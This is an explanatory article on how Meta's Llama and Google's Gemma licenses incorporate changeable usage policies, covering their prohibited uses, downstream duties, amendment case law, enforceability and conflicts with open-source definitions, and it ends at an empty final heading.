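# Changeable usage policies in the Llama and Gemma model licenses

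## How a separate usage policy becomes part of the license

Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are families of language models that anyone can download. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With the weights, a user can run the model on their own hardware, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) and give copies to other people. Such models are said to have "open weights", a term that describes only access to the files. Lawful use of the files depends on the license, a contract in which the company permits copying and use on certain conditions.

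The Llama and Gemma licenses both require the user to follow a usage policy, a list of things that nobody may do with the model. Meta calls its list the Acceptable Use Policy, and Google calls its list the Prohibited Use Policy. Each company keeps its policy on a separate web page and makes it part of the license with one sentence. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The contract names a second document, which then counts as part of the contract as if the parties had copied it in. Businesses do the same with price lists and technical standards. The Llama and Gemma policies, however, are each on the website of one of the parties, who may be able to edit the policy, and a user who breaks a rule in it can lose the right to use the model.

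### The Llama license

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) took effect on April 5, 2025. It binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes any part of the model. Section 1(a) gives these licensees a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the "Llama Materials", meaning the model and its documentation. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out has no rights under the license until Meta chooses to grant them.

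Section 1(b)(iv) of the Llama license requires the licensee's use to comply with the law and adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy at a given web address, "which is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". Under Section 6, Meta may terminate the agreement if the licensee breaches any of its terms, including those in the policy. The licensee must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them.

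In an example from Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company wants to use Llama to help manage a city's power grid, but the policy forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure. Because the policy is part of the agreement, a company that went ahead would breach the agreement, and Meta could end its license. Section 6 does not require Meta to give a warning or a chance to fix the breach, but the license ends only if Meta decides to end it. By contrast, if a licensee sues over Llama, claiming that the model infringes the licensee's intellectual property, the license ends automatically on the day the suit is filed.

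Meta would first have to learn of the breach, and it says in the same FAQ that it cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or get out of it. The *Meta Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Meta no credit on how it enforces the policy or how often, because Meta had disclosed neither.

The license identifies the policy by its web address, without a date or version, and even that address can change. On the Hugging Face page for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, a small model from September 2024, users see the full license and policy before they can download anything. The license there points to a page on Meta's Llama website. The copy of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) on the company's developer site has the same clauses but points to a page on that site.

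### The Gemma terms

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, which has its own license. Here too, a person accepts the terms by using the model, wherever they got it. The terms define "Agreement" to expressly include any terms incorporated by reference, so the usage policy is part of the contract.

Section 3.2 of the Gemma terms forbids the uses listed in the Prohibited Use Policy and incorporates that policy in almost the same words as Meta's license. Unlike Meta's license, it also gives Google the right to restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that Google reasonably believes violates the agreement. On this wording, Google does not have to prove a violation first. It is unclear how Google could restrict a copy on someone's own computer, since the terms describe no technical means of doing so. It is easier to see how Google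 could act when a company runs Gemma on its servers for customers, because Google can approach that company.

Section 4.5 lets Google terminate for breach of any term, and it requires users to delete more than Meta's license does. The user must delete all copies of Gemma and all "Model Derivatives" in their possession or control. A Model Derivative can be a modified Gemma, a work based on Gemma, or another model trained to perform like Gemma, including one trained on Gemma's output. Under the Llama license, the user must delete the Llama Materials "and any portion thereof", and owns their modifications. This deletion requirement probably still covers a fine-tuned Llama, which contains most of the original weights, but it would be hard to apply to an unrelated model that was only trained on Llama's output.

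### What the policies forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has five headings. Users may not:

- break the law or violate other people's rights, which covers terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, unlicensed professional practice and malware;
- take part in activities that risk death or bodily harm;
- deceive people, for instance through fraud, disinformation, fake reviews or passing off the model's output as human work;
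- fail to tell end users about known dangers of their system;
- connect the model to tools designed for unlawful or harmful ends.

The February 21, 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits many of the same uses. It bars dangerous or illegal activity and content that infringes rights, harms people, or is meant to mislead. It also bars sexually explicit material, except for scientific, educational, documentary, or artistic purposes.

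Much of what these policies prohibit is already illegal, and a user who violates those terms loses the model in addition to facing any legal penalty. The bans on lawful work matter more to an ordinary business. Meta prohibits military uses and use in the nuclear industry, critical infrastructure, transportation technology and heavy machinery, but has no general ban on sexual content. Google has no general ban on military or infrastructure use, but it prohibits automated decisions in finance, employment, healthcare, housing and insurance.

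The scope of that last entry may depend on the drafting, because Google placed it under the heading of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". A bank that openly uses Gemma to decide on loans could argue that the heading does not describe its use, but a cautious lawyer would read the entry on its own and advise against the project. Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others whose use is doubtful or forbidden to write in, and considers their requests case by case.

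The list of prohibited uses also depends on the model, because Meta publishes a separate policy for each release. The Llama 4 policy has an entry against removing safety measures and one about harmful third-party tools, while Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has neither.

### The European Union exclusion

The policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 also contain a paragraph that limits who receives rights under the license. For multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, the rights in section 1(a) of the license "are not being granted" to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. The Llama 3 policy has no such paragraph.

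A company in Munich could therefore obey every rule on the policy's list and still have no license for a multimodal Llama model. Section 1(a) of the license describes the grant as worldwide, but the usage policy, which the license incorporates, limits that grant. Someone who read only the license would wrongly conclude that the company could use the model. The policy can thus determine who has a license, as well as how licensees must behave.

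Under Meta's FAQ, the restriction on multimodal models depends on where a company has its main place of business. A company based outside the EU may let developers in its EU offices work with the models, and may sell products containing them to European customers. Its EU affiliates may not help develop or distribute those products. An EU resident who works directly for a foreign company may use the models at work but not for private projects. End users of a finished product are exempt.

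The EU exclusion does not cover text-only models, although the paragraph appears in their policies too. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked about the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and Meta's account replied that the model handles only text and that the restriction applies only to multimodal models. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models also blocked access from the EU.

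### How the rules reach downstream users

Many people get a model from someone other than Meta or Google, either by downloading a fine-tuned version or by using an application that contains the model. Both companies try to apply their rules to these people too, but they place different duties on whoever passes the model on.

| Duty when passing the model on | Llama 4 license | Gemma terms |
|---|---|---|
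| Give recipients a copy of the license | Yes | Yes |
| Put the use restrictions into one's own agreement with recipients, as an enforceable term | No | Yes |
| Notify recipients that the restrictions apply | No separate duty | Yes |
| Include a "Notice" text file | Yes | Yes, except for a hosted service |
| Mark modified files | No | Yes |
| Display "Built with Llama" | Yes, for products, services and derivative works | No equivalent |
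| Begin the name of a model trained with Llama, or on its output, with "Llama" | Yes | No equivalent |

The second row shows the main difference. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes Gemma and gives the result to a software firm, which builds it into an application for hospitals. Section 3.1 of Google's terms requires the laboratory to make the use restrictions an enforceable part of its agreement with the firm. The firm is then distributing a Model Derivative, so it must do the same in its agreement with the hospitals. It cannot avoid this duty by keeping the model on its own servers, because Google counts access over the internet as distribution. Each hospital therefore promises the firm that it will follow Google's policy, and the firm can enforce that promise. The laboratory and the firm may add their own terms as long as these do not conflict with Google's.

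Meta binds downstream users more directly. The redistributor passes on a copy of the license, and the recipient, by using the model, enters into an agreement with Meta that includes the policy. The redistributor does not have to write the policy into its own contracts, but it has some responsibility because the policy forbids licensees to "allow others to use" Llama for the listed purposes. Google's terms also bind users directly, so a downstream Gemma user may owe the same duty to both Google and a supplier.

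### The Swallow models

The Gemma rules can apply to a model that contains no part of Gemma. Swallow, a Japanese project run by two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the national research institute AIST, adapts language models developed abroad to Japanese. According to Swallow LLM, the first version of Llama 3.1 Swallow came out on October 8, 2024. The team announced that anyone could use the models for research or business if they complied with Meta's Llama 3.1 license.

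However, the team had used text generated by Gemma 2 to train two of the models to follow instructions. It later published a correction, Swallow LLM's *Regarding the License and Terms of Use Amendment for Llama 3.1 Swallow*. The team concluded that the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter "Instruct" models were Model Derivatives of Gemma under part (iii) of Google's definition. It amended their terms to require users to comply with both the Llama license and Gemma's use restrictions, and it updated the download packages. The base models, built without Gemma's text, kept their old terms.

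The Swallow team may not have had to apply the Gemma terms to its Llama models. Google's definition of a Model Derivative covers training on Gemma's output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", and a team that wants a better Japanese assistant could say it had another purpose. Google also states that output is not in itself a Model Derivative. The Swallow team took the cautious reading, and others downstream followed it. NVIDIA, which offers one of the models as a trial service, lists both the Llama 3.1 license and the Gemma terms as governing its use. On Hugging Face, torotoki asked in *Is the license "gemma"?* whether that was the right license for a Llama model, and the team had to explain which versions it applied to.

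Users of a Llama model therefore had to follow two companies' lists of forbidden uses. Because Google's deletion requirement extends to Model Derivatives, a breach of the Gemma terms could also require the team to delete models it had built on Llama. The team accepted both companies' terms again in June 2025. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025) describes a model tuned on data from Gemma 3, whose users must comply with both sets of terms.

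The team has also applied the principle in the other direction. Swallow LLM (2025) placed a set of models based on Gemma 2 under the Llama 3.3 license in addition to Google's terms, because Llama had generated some of their training data. Meta's license explicitly requires only that a model trained on Llama's output have a name that begins with "Llama". For a later model, the team chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license without a usage policy. Swallow LLM (2026) explained that it had "carefully curated and rebuilt the training data" to make this possible.

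### How often the terms survive reuse

The Swallow team noticed the problem and corrected its terms, but developers who build a model with usage rules into their software seldom show those rules in the software's license. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call license drift, the loss of license obligations as people build on one another's work. They collected the records of about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, up to April 22, 2025, and picked out 9,112 popular ones. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that named these models, and analyzed each file's structure to keep only those whose code loads or runs a model. That left about 136,000 software projects using 6,999 models. They used a scanning tool to identify the licenses in each project and compared them with the model's license.

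Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the researchers classed 128,568 (35.5%) as license conflicts. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning license, the category for licenses with rules on use, while the project had a permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which requires little more than keeping the license text and the author's notice. Only 0.4% of the links from a model with a machine-learning license led to a project that also had one.

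The 35.5% depends heavily on the researchers' own rules for what counts as a conflict. When they applied two older sets of rules to the same links, the rate fell to 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older sets miss the special terms of machine-learning licenses, above all the duty to include the original terms in any application, even one whose own code has a different license. That reading of the duty is fair, but it may not fit every project in the sample. A short program that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs does not necessarily contain or distribute Llama, and the person who runs it may have to accept Meta's license there. The 0.4% is better evidence for a more modest claim, that someone who reads only the project's own license will almost never learn that a usage policy applies to the model the project uses.

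Fine-tuned models are a cleaner test because they normally contain the original weights or changes to them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face in which one derives from the other. The license label differed in 14.98% of the pairs, so most developers kept the original label. When developers changed the Gemma label, they most often changed it to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no use restrictions. Some of these developers may still have included Google's terms in their files, since the label is only a tag on a web page. Any who did not include them failed to meet the duty that section 3.1 imposes, and the next user would have had no sign of the policy.

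Developers also neglect much lighter duties, so dislike of usage policies cannot be the whole explanation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full license text. Among applications that used models with both the license text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

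## How the policy can change, and whom a change binds

A developer who passes on every required document may still pass on an outdated usage policy, because the policy stays on the company's website, where the company can change it. Lawyers call a change that one party makes without the other's fresh agreement a unilateral amendment. Someone who downloads the model after the change accepts the new rules. It is much less clear whether those rules bind people who already have the model.

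### The wording on changes

At the top of the Gemma policy, Google "reserves the right to update" it "from time to time". Google does not promise notice or time to adjust, and it does not distinguish existing users from new ones. The right covers only the policy, and the Gemma terms have no clause on changing the terms themselves. Section 4.1, headed "Updates", lets Google update "Gemma", but the terms define Gemma as the models and their weights.

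The Llama license has no clause on amendments, so Meta's power to change its policy has to be inferred. The Llama 4 policy only gives an address for "the most recent copy", which implies that Meta may post newer copies. The phrase does not commit a licensee to accept them in advance, and a court could read it as only telling licensees where to find the policy.

Meta publishes a separate policy for each release, so it can write stricter rules for its next model without changing the older policies. Google has one policy for all Gemma models before Gemma 4, so a ban prompted by the newest of those models would also appear in the rules for the oldest.

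### What Meta and Google have changed so far

The first Gemma models came out on February 21, 2024, under terms that also required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the clause that day in *Gemma* and disliked it because people often run their own copy of a model to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. The license for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and one from BigScience, a research collaboration, contained the same requirement.

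The duty also affected which rules a user had to follow, since anyone who moves to a newer release accepts the terms posted at that time. Google later dropped the duty, and its terms of March 24, 2025 keep only the statement that it may update Gemma. The numbered sections are the same in the April 2026 version. Google's *Terms of Use archive* (2024) links to earlier versions, which helps a user who needs to prove what they accepted.

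Meta's edits are harder to notice. The Llama 3.2 license that Meta ships with the model and the copy on its developer site have different links for the policy, documentation and downloads. Both copies show the model's release date, September 25, 2024, but not when Meta last modified the text. The two policy pages may contain the same rules, but if Meta ever updated only one, a licensee could argue that their contract names the other.

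The most important known change to Meta's rules relaxed its ban on military use without removing it. In November 2024, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model, a use that Meta called unauthorized. Meta also extended its permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions.

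Meta published the Llama 4 policy five months after the first announcement, and it still forbids military use. A defense firm outside these arrangements would have to ask Meta for individual permission. Two firms doing the same work with the same model can therefore have different rights, and neither could learn this from the policy.

Neither Meta nor Google is known to have added a ban to the usage policy for a model it had already released. The software company Wind River hosts copies of the March 2025 Gemma terms and of the usage policy, which still has the date of the first Gemma release. This suggests that Google did not change the policy for at least a year.

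### Stability AI's ban on sexual content

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tightened its rules for models that people already had. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on July 31, 2025, and prohibits sexually explicit content. The ban covers illegal pornography, intimate images of people who did not consent, and any "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". Unlike Google's ban, it has no exception for scientific or artistic work. The policy expressly applies to people who host the weights themselves.

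Many of those people had accepted a license that gave Stability AI a firmer basis for changing the rules than Meta or Google has. Stability AI's Community License, updated on July 5, 2024 (Stability AI, 2024), incorporates the usage policy and defines it as the policy at a given address, "as may be updated from time to time". The company's non-commercial license of December 2023 (Stability AI, 2023) has the same wording. Licensees who read only the license would have known that the policy could change.

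| | Llama | Gemma before Gemma 4 | Stability AI Community License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express right to update the usage policy | None | In the policy | In the license |
| Models under one policy | One release | All | All the company's models |
| License described as "revocable" | No | No | Yes |
| Clause stating that the agreement is complete | No | Yes | No |

Civitai, a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them, acted before the new policy took effect. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) described the ban as a new restriction. From July 30, Civitai withdrew Stability AI's "Core Models", including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, from its image generator. It also withdrew 563 models and add-ons that users had built from them. It removed fewer than 6,000 existing sexual and other mature images made with these models and gave their uploaders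 seven days to download their work.

People could still download the 563 derivatives and run them at home. The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, two older and very popular models. This is probably because Stability AI had released them under licenses that list the forbidden uses in their own text, which editing a web page could not change.

Civitai's response is good evidence that a new ban can quickly change what a large website offers, but weaker evidence that the ban was legally binding, because Civitai chose to comply and no court considered whether it had to. Civitai knew about the change in advance and had worked "right up to the deadline" to limit the disruption. A hobbyist who downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 2024 and never looked at the policy again would have a better argument that the ban did not apply to them.

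Stability AI may have revised the policy again since. On September 1, 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, saved a copy dated September 30, 2026. This suggests that the company posted a new version about a month before it was due to take effect.

### The same model, downloaded before and after a change

Suppose company A downloads Gemma 3 in June 2025 and uses it to write advertisements for election candidates. In June 2026, Google adds political advertising to its list of prohibited uses. (This ban is invented for the example.) A month later, company B downloads the same files for the same purpose.

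B must follow the ban because the terms it accepted incorporated a policy that already contained the ban. A accepted the terms of March 2025, when the policy allowed its work. Either that earlier policy still applies to A, or A must follow the current one.

Google would first argue that A agreed in 2025 that the list could change, because section 1.1(a) makes incorporated terms part of the agreement and one of those terms reserves the right to update the policy. Google could add that this term would serve little purpose unless it bound people like A, since newcomers like B accept whatever policy is on the page when they arrive.

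Section 4.8 gives A less help than it first appears to. A would cite its statement that the agreement "states all the terms agreed between the parties", and would argue that a ban that did not exist in 2025 was hardly an agreed term. The words "as of the date of acceptance" also seem to fix the contract at that date. But they directly follow a statement that the agreement supersedes "all other agreements between the parties", so they more naturally mean that the Gemma terms replace any earlier deal that A and Google had when A accepted. A also accepted Google's right to update the policy, and section 4.8 does not remove that right.

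A's better argument is that the reservation does not mention existing users, and that section 3.2 incorporates the policy "hereby", which suggests the version that existed at the time. California law governs the Gemma terms, and California courts can resolve remaining uncertainty against the party that wrote the contract. On the wording alone, Google still probably has the stronger case that it kept some power to change A's rules, but the wording does not settle how Google must use that power.

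A could also lose its older rules by accident. If it downloads another Gemma model from Google's list in August 2026, it accepts the terms again, which now include the ban. The terms define "Gemma" as the whole set of listed models, and under section 4.8 the new agreement replaces earlier ones on the same subject, so the ban would probably also cover A's old copy of Gemma 3.

Keeping the original terms is not always an advantage. Someone who accepted the Gemma terms in February 2024 agreed to try to use the latest version. If acceptance fixes the contract, that person still has that duty, although Google no longer asks it of anyone else and would have little reason to enforce it.

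### What courts require before a change takes effect

US courts have mostly dealt with changed terms in disputes over consumer services. The leading case is *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone service and posted a revised contract on its website, with new charges and a requirement to take disputes to private arbitration. Douglas used the service for four years without learning of the changes. The court held that the new terms did not bind him. It reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer, which a customer cannot accept without knowing about it, and that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

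*Stover v. Experian Holdings* (2020) is closer to Gemma's situation, because the original contract let the company change its terms. Rachel Stover had bought a credit-score subscription in 2014, visited the company's website again in 2018, and wanted to rely on the newer terms posted there. The Ninth Circuit applied the 2014 terms. It held that both sides must have notice of a change even where the contract allows changes, and that one visit years later was not enough.

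If Google edited its policy without telling anyone, the new ban would probably not bind A. Google would find it hard to notify everyone, because many people get Gemma from other websites or from each other. It would have a much better case if it wrote to A, or if A saw the new policy and kept using Gemma.

Even then, A's continued use might not count as agreement. A telephone customer who stays after a notice accepts a service that the company could otherwise stop providing. But A already has the model, and under section 4.5 Google can end the agreement only for a breach. By continuing, A may simply be using the rights it received in 2025. Google could reply that using Gemma counts as acceptance under the terms. But under section 4.5 the agreement begins on acceptance, which fits a single event better than a new contract every time the model runs.

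The kind of change matters as well. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a bank relied on its contractual right to change its terms when it sent customers a notice adding an arbitration clause. A California appeals court refused to apply the clause because customers could not have expected the bank to use that right to add an entirely new kind of term. The ruling would not help A much if Google added another entry to a list of forbidden uses, since a right to update such a list exists for that purpose. It would help A more if Google used the policy to introduce a fee.

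Google's best answer to these cases is that they concern contracts for services, while Gemma is free. US courts have often allowed a copyright owner to withdraw a permission given for nothing in return, and an owner who can withdraw a permission can presumably narrow it. A would answer that it did give something in return, by promising to follow the use restrictions and pass them on, and that Google had agreed to end the license only for a breach. Stability AI's position is stronger because its license is expressly revocable. The argument also depends on the weights being protected by copyright.

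### Whether the policies are enforceable at all

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright protects expression by human authors, but an automated process sets a model's weights. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a user does not need a license to copy or run them, and the company must rely on contract law alone.

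A usage policy would be weaker if it could be enforced only as a contract and not through copyright. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas copyright holds against everyone, so a downstream user who never saw the terms might owe Meta or Google nothing. The remedies would also be weaker. A copyright owner can often get a court order against copying, and in some cases a fixed sum without proof of loss. A company suing for breach of contract normally has to prove how much it lost, which is difficult when it gave the model away.

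Henderson and Lemley also see a risk that federal copyright law would override the contract claim. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by a website that had forbidden visitors to copy its song lyrics. The court considered the claim too similar to a copyright claim, and the website did not own the copyright. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts over material that copyright does not protect, as in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), about a telephone directory on disc. Henderson and Lemley expect that rules against harmful uses are less likely to be overridden than rules against building competing models. A ban on running a power grid with Llama, for example, restricts how a person uses the model, so it is less like a ban on copying.

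Not everyone agrees that model weights lack copyright protection. A developer could argue that the weights reflect its staff's creative choices in selecting the training data and designing the model. No court is known to have ruled on whether the Llama or Gemma weights are protected, or on which version of a usage policy binds someone who downloaded a model before the policy changed. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued to enforce such terms, although users broke them regularly.

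The policies are hard to enforce even if the contract is valid. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The developers alone had chosen these restrictions, and they seldom explained how they enforced them. Developers usually penalize users by limiting how many requests they can make or by closing their accounts, but neither works against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

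## The conflict with open-source licensing rules

Critics of the Llama and Gemma licenses often conflate two objections. The first is that the licenses limit what people may do with the models. The second is that the company may be able to change those limits after someone has come to depend on a model. A license can have either problem without the other. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which some AI researchers promote, have only the first problem because they limit use through a fixed list in the license itself. A license that banned nothing today but let the company add bans next year would have only the second.

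The standards critics apply come from three organizations. The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD), which has ten criteria for software licenses. In October 2024, it added the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The Free Software Foundation campaigns for everyone's freedom to run, study, change and share software, and numbers these four freedoms from zero. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux operating system, has its own guidelines, which the OSD closely follows. Debian's members also use thought experiments to judge licenses, including the "Tentacles of Evil" test.

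| Standard | Limits on use | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| OSD | No discrimination against "any person or group of persons" (point 5); no restriction on using the program "in a specific field of endeavor" (point 6) | No rule |
| Free Software Definition | "The freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose" (freedom 0) | The developer must not have the power to "retroactively add restrictions to its terms" |
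| OSAID | Freedom to "use the system for any purpose and without having to ask for permission" | No rule |
| Debian's "Tentacles of Evil" test | Left to Debian's guidelines, which match OSD points 5 and 6 | "The license cannot allow even the author to take away the required freedoms" |

### Limits on use

Both licenses break point 6 of the Open Source Definition, which forbids restrictions on fields of endeavor. Meta bans the use of Llama to run critical infrastructure, and Google bans the use of Gemma for automated insurance decisions. Meta's license also breaks point 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, because it sets a 700-million-user threshold and excludes the European Union. The Gemma terms have no user threshold, so their main conflict is with point 6.

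The OSAID goes further than freedom 0 by specifying that users must not have to ask for permission. An electric company that wants to use Llama on a power grid would have to ask Meta, which might well agree. A license that requires users to ask fails the OSAID even if the company behind it grants every request.

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in July 2023. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023) argued that the license was not open source because it limited commercial use by some companies and imposed a usage policy. The organization explained that open-source licenses do not restrict fields of use because nobody can know in advance what software will be good for. Linux, for example, came to be used in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's policy prohibits work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances,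 where a language model might do a great deal of good.

The same statement objects even to the rule that users must obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Under that rule, a dissident who used Llama to write criticism that is illegal in their country could also breach a contract with an American company.

Freedom 0 has always allowed harmful uses, and its supporters knew this. At a 2022 panel, Stefano Maffulli, then the head of the Open Source Initiative, recalled that early free-software developers understood that their programs could end up in weapons. According to the transcript in the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, he said they chose not to restrict use because restrictions would slow the whole field down and achieve very little.

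Meta disputes the OSAID, but rejecting that definition does not make Llama open source. In 2025, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argued that there was "no need to bring up" the new definition, because the Llama 3 licenses already failed freedom 0 and OSD points 5 and 6. The argument is sound because both older standards predate modern language models and neither depends on a definition of open-source AI. However, the statement overstates the European exclusion by describing it as covering the model in general, when it covers only multimodal versions.

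The Free Software Foundation reached the same verdict on the Llama 3.1 license in January 2025. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), it told people not to use the license "nor any software released under it". Its main complaint was that the license gives Meta powers "that should only be exercised through lawmaking by democratically-elected governments". Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April 2026 the foundation also called the RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical, so its objections are not limited to large companies or to lists kept on websites.

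Karen Sandler, a lawyer who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, raised a more practical difficulty with the Llama 2 policy. She found the forbidden behaviors "very expansively written" and open to subjective application (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023, *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*). It is unclear, for example, whether a mass email would count as spam, or a reasonable but critical article as defamation. Courts have worked out answers to such questions over many years, but under the license Meta makes the first judgment. Sandler also saw no public drafting or comment process, which might have exposed these problems before release.

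Luis Villa, a lawyer who has helped draft several open-source licenses, had made a similar complaint about RAIL a year earlier. In *Open(ish) ML* (2022), slides for a talk to Linux Foundation lawyers, he objected that the license tries to fit all of criminal, tort and human rights law into a one-page appendix. Meta's policy is open to the same criticism, because it covers terrorism, harassment, fraud and professional licensing in a few lines each.

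### How Google and Meta defend the limits

Google avoided part of this dispute by not calling Gemma open source. *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), which Google published on the day of the first release, described Gemma as an "open model", meaning that anyone can get the weights but the terms vary and may not be open source. Google said it was "precise about the language" because it supports open source, and it credited the OSD's rules against discrimination with enabling collaboration across industries. It left those rules out of the Gemma terms because a lack of restrictions "can raise risks" when a malicious actor has the model.

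This explanation answers the charge of mislabeling, but the limits are no easier for a bank or an insurer to work under. Google did not explain in the post why it had also reserved the right to change them.

Meta has kept the open-source label. In January 2025, a reader quoted on Slashdot pointed out that the Llama website's front page advertised "open-source AI models" that people could "deploy anywhere". When the OSAID came out, Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not fit current models. It described its license and usage policy as guardrails against harmful uses. At the SXSW conference in 2025, a panelist discussing Llama said that Meta relies on acceptable use policies instead of a "one-size-fits-all" approach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SXSW Retrospective*.

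Preventing harm is a reason to restrict how a model is used, but not a reason to call the restricted model open source. The policy may also protect Meta. Another Slashdot reader suggested that a harassment victim would sue Meta because it has money, and that the policy lets Meta reply that the harasser had no permission. A third reader doubted that Meta needed a long list for this, since the license already requires users to obey the law and to cover Meta's costs if someone sues over their use.

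Some supporters of openness would accept limits on use. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, agreed in *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023) that Llama 2 was not open source, but argued that use restrictions could become part of an updated standard. Tarkowski objected much more to the clauses that protected Meta from competitors, especially a ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Meta replaced that ban with the rule on names in the Llama 3.1 license.

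The disagreement is partly about the term "open source". According to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some participants at an event on RAIL licenses proposed calling models with use restrictions "responsible source" instead. A new name would satisfy those who want to protect the meaning of "open source", but not the Free Software Foundation, which thinks developers should not impose such restrictions under any name.

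### Changes after the user has committed

Neither the OSD nor the OSAID mentions amendments. If Google deleted every entry in the Gemma policy but kept its right to update the page, the license, read literally, would restrict no field of endeavor and would comply with point 6 until Google added a ban. A reviewer could reasonably object that a freedom that Google can end by editing the page is not the freedom the definition requires, but that is an inference from the purpose of the rules. The Open Source Initiative's 2023 and 2025 statements on Llama relied on the existing limits and did not discuss Meta's power to change them.

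The Free Software Definition expressly excludes software whose developer can revoke the license or add restrictions retroactively when the user has done nothing wrong. Google's right to update its Gemma policy appears to conflict with this rule, unless an update binds only people who accept the terms afterwards. For Llama, the answer depends on whether Meta can change the policy for existing users, which the license leaves unclear.

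Debian's "Tentacles of Evil" test is about how the same power could be used against users. In its scenario, a program's author goes to work for an evil corporation, or such a corporation buys the company that made the program. The corporation wants to make users miserable, stop them from using the program or expose them to lawsuits. A license passes only if its terms would stop the corporation from taking users' freedoms away.

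Gemma would probably fail the test. A hostile owner could add "advertising" or "customer service" to the Prohibited Use Policy, wait for businesses to breach it, and then terminate their licenses and demand that they delete their models. A court might well refuse to enforce a ban that the businesses had never heard of, but they would have to go to court to find out. Google is not known to have added a ban so far, which is a fair reason to think the danger is small in practice, but the present owner's good behavior does not count in the test. Stability AI has already tightened such a policy without any change of ownership.

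Another of Debian's thought experiments concerns a castaway on a desert island with a solar-powered computer. Debian's members use it to reject licenses that require people to send changes back to the author, which the castaway cannot do. The castaway could not check a usage policy for updates either. Someone running Gemma on a machine without internet access is in much the same position.

A Slashdot reader who linked to an article by Shuji Sado, a Japanese open-source advocate, wrote that Meta can update the Llama policy "at any time" and so trap all its users, including customers of services that run on Llama. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *The Hidden Traps in Meta’s Llama License*, also recommended Sado's articles. The reader's claim is stronger than the license supports, because the license contains no amendment clause. But a company that uses Llama has to plan for the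 possibility that Meta interprets the license this way.

A changeable policy also undermines one of the main purposes of a license. At the 2022 panel, Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described a license as an "area of certainty". People who stay within its terms know that the author will not sue them, so they can safely build on the work. If the author can change the policy later, they can't count on that assurance lasting.

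Free-software licenses also change, but without creating this problem. The GNU General Public License, which covers Linux and many other programs, has had three versions. When the Free Software Foundation publishes a new one, people who received a program under an older version can keep following that version. Many authors also let recipients choose the newer terms.

### The cost to developers and companies

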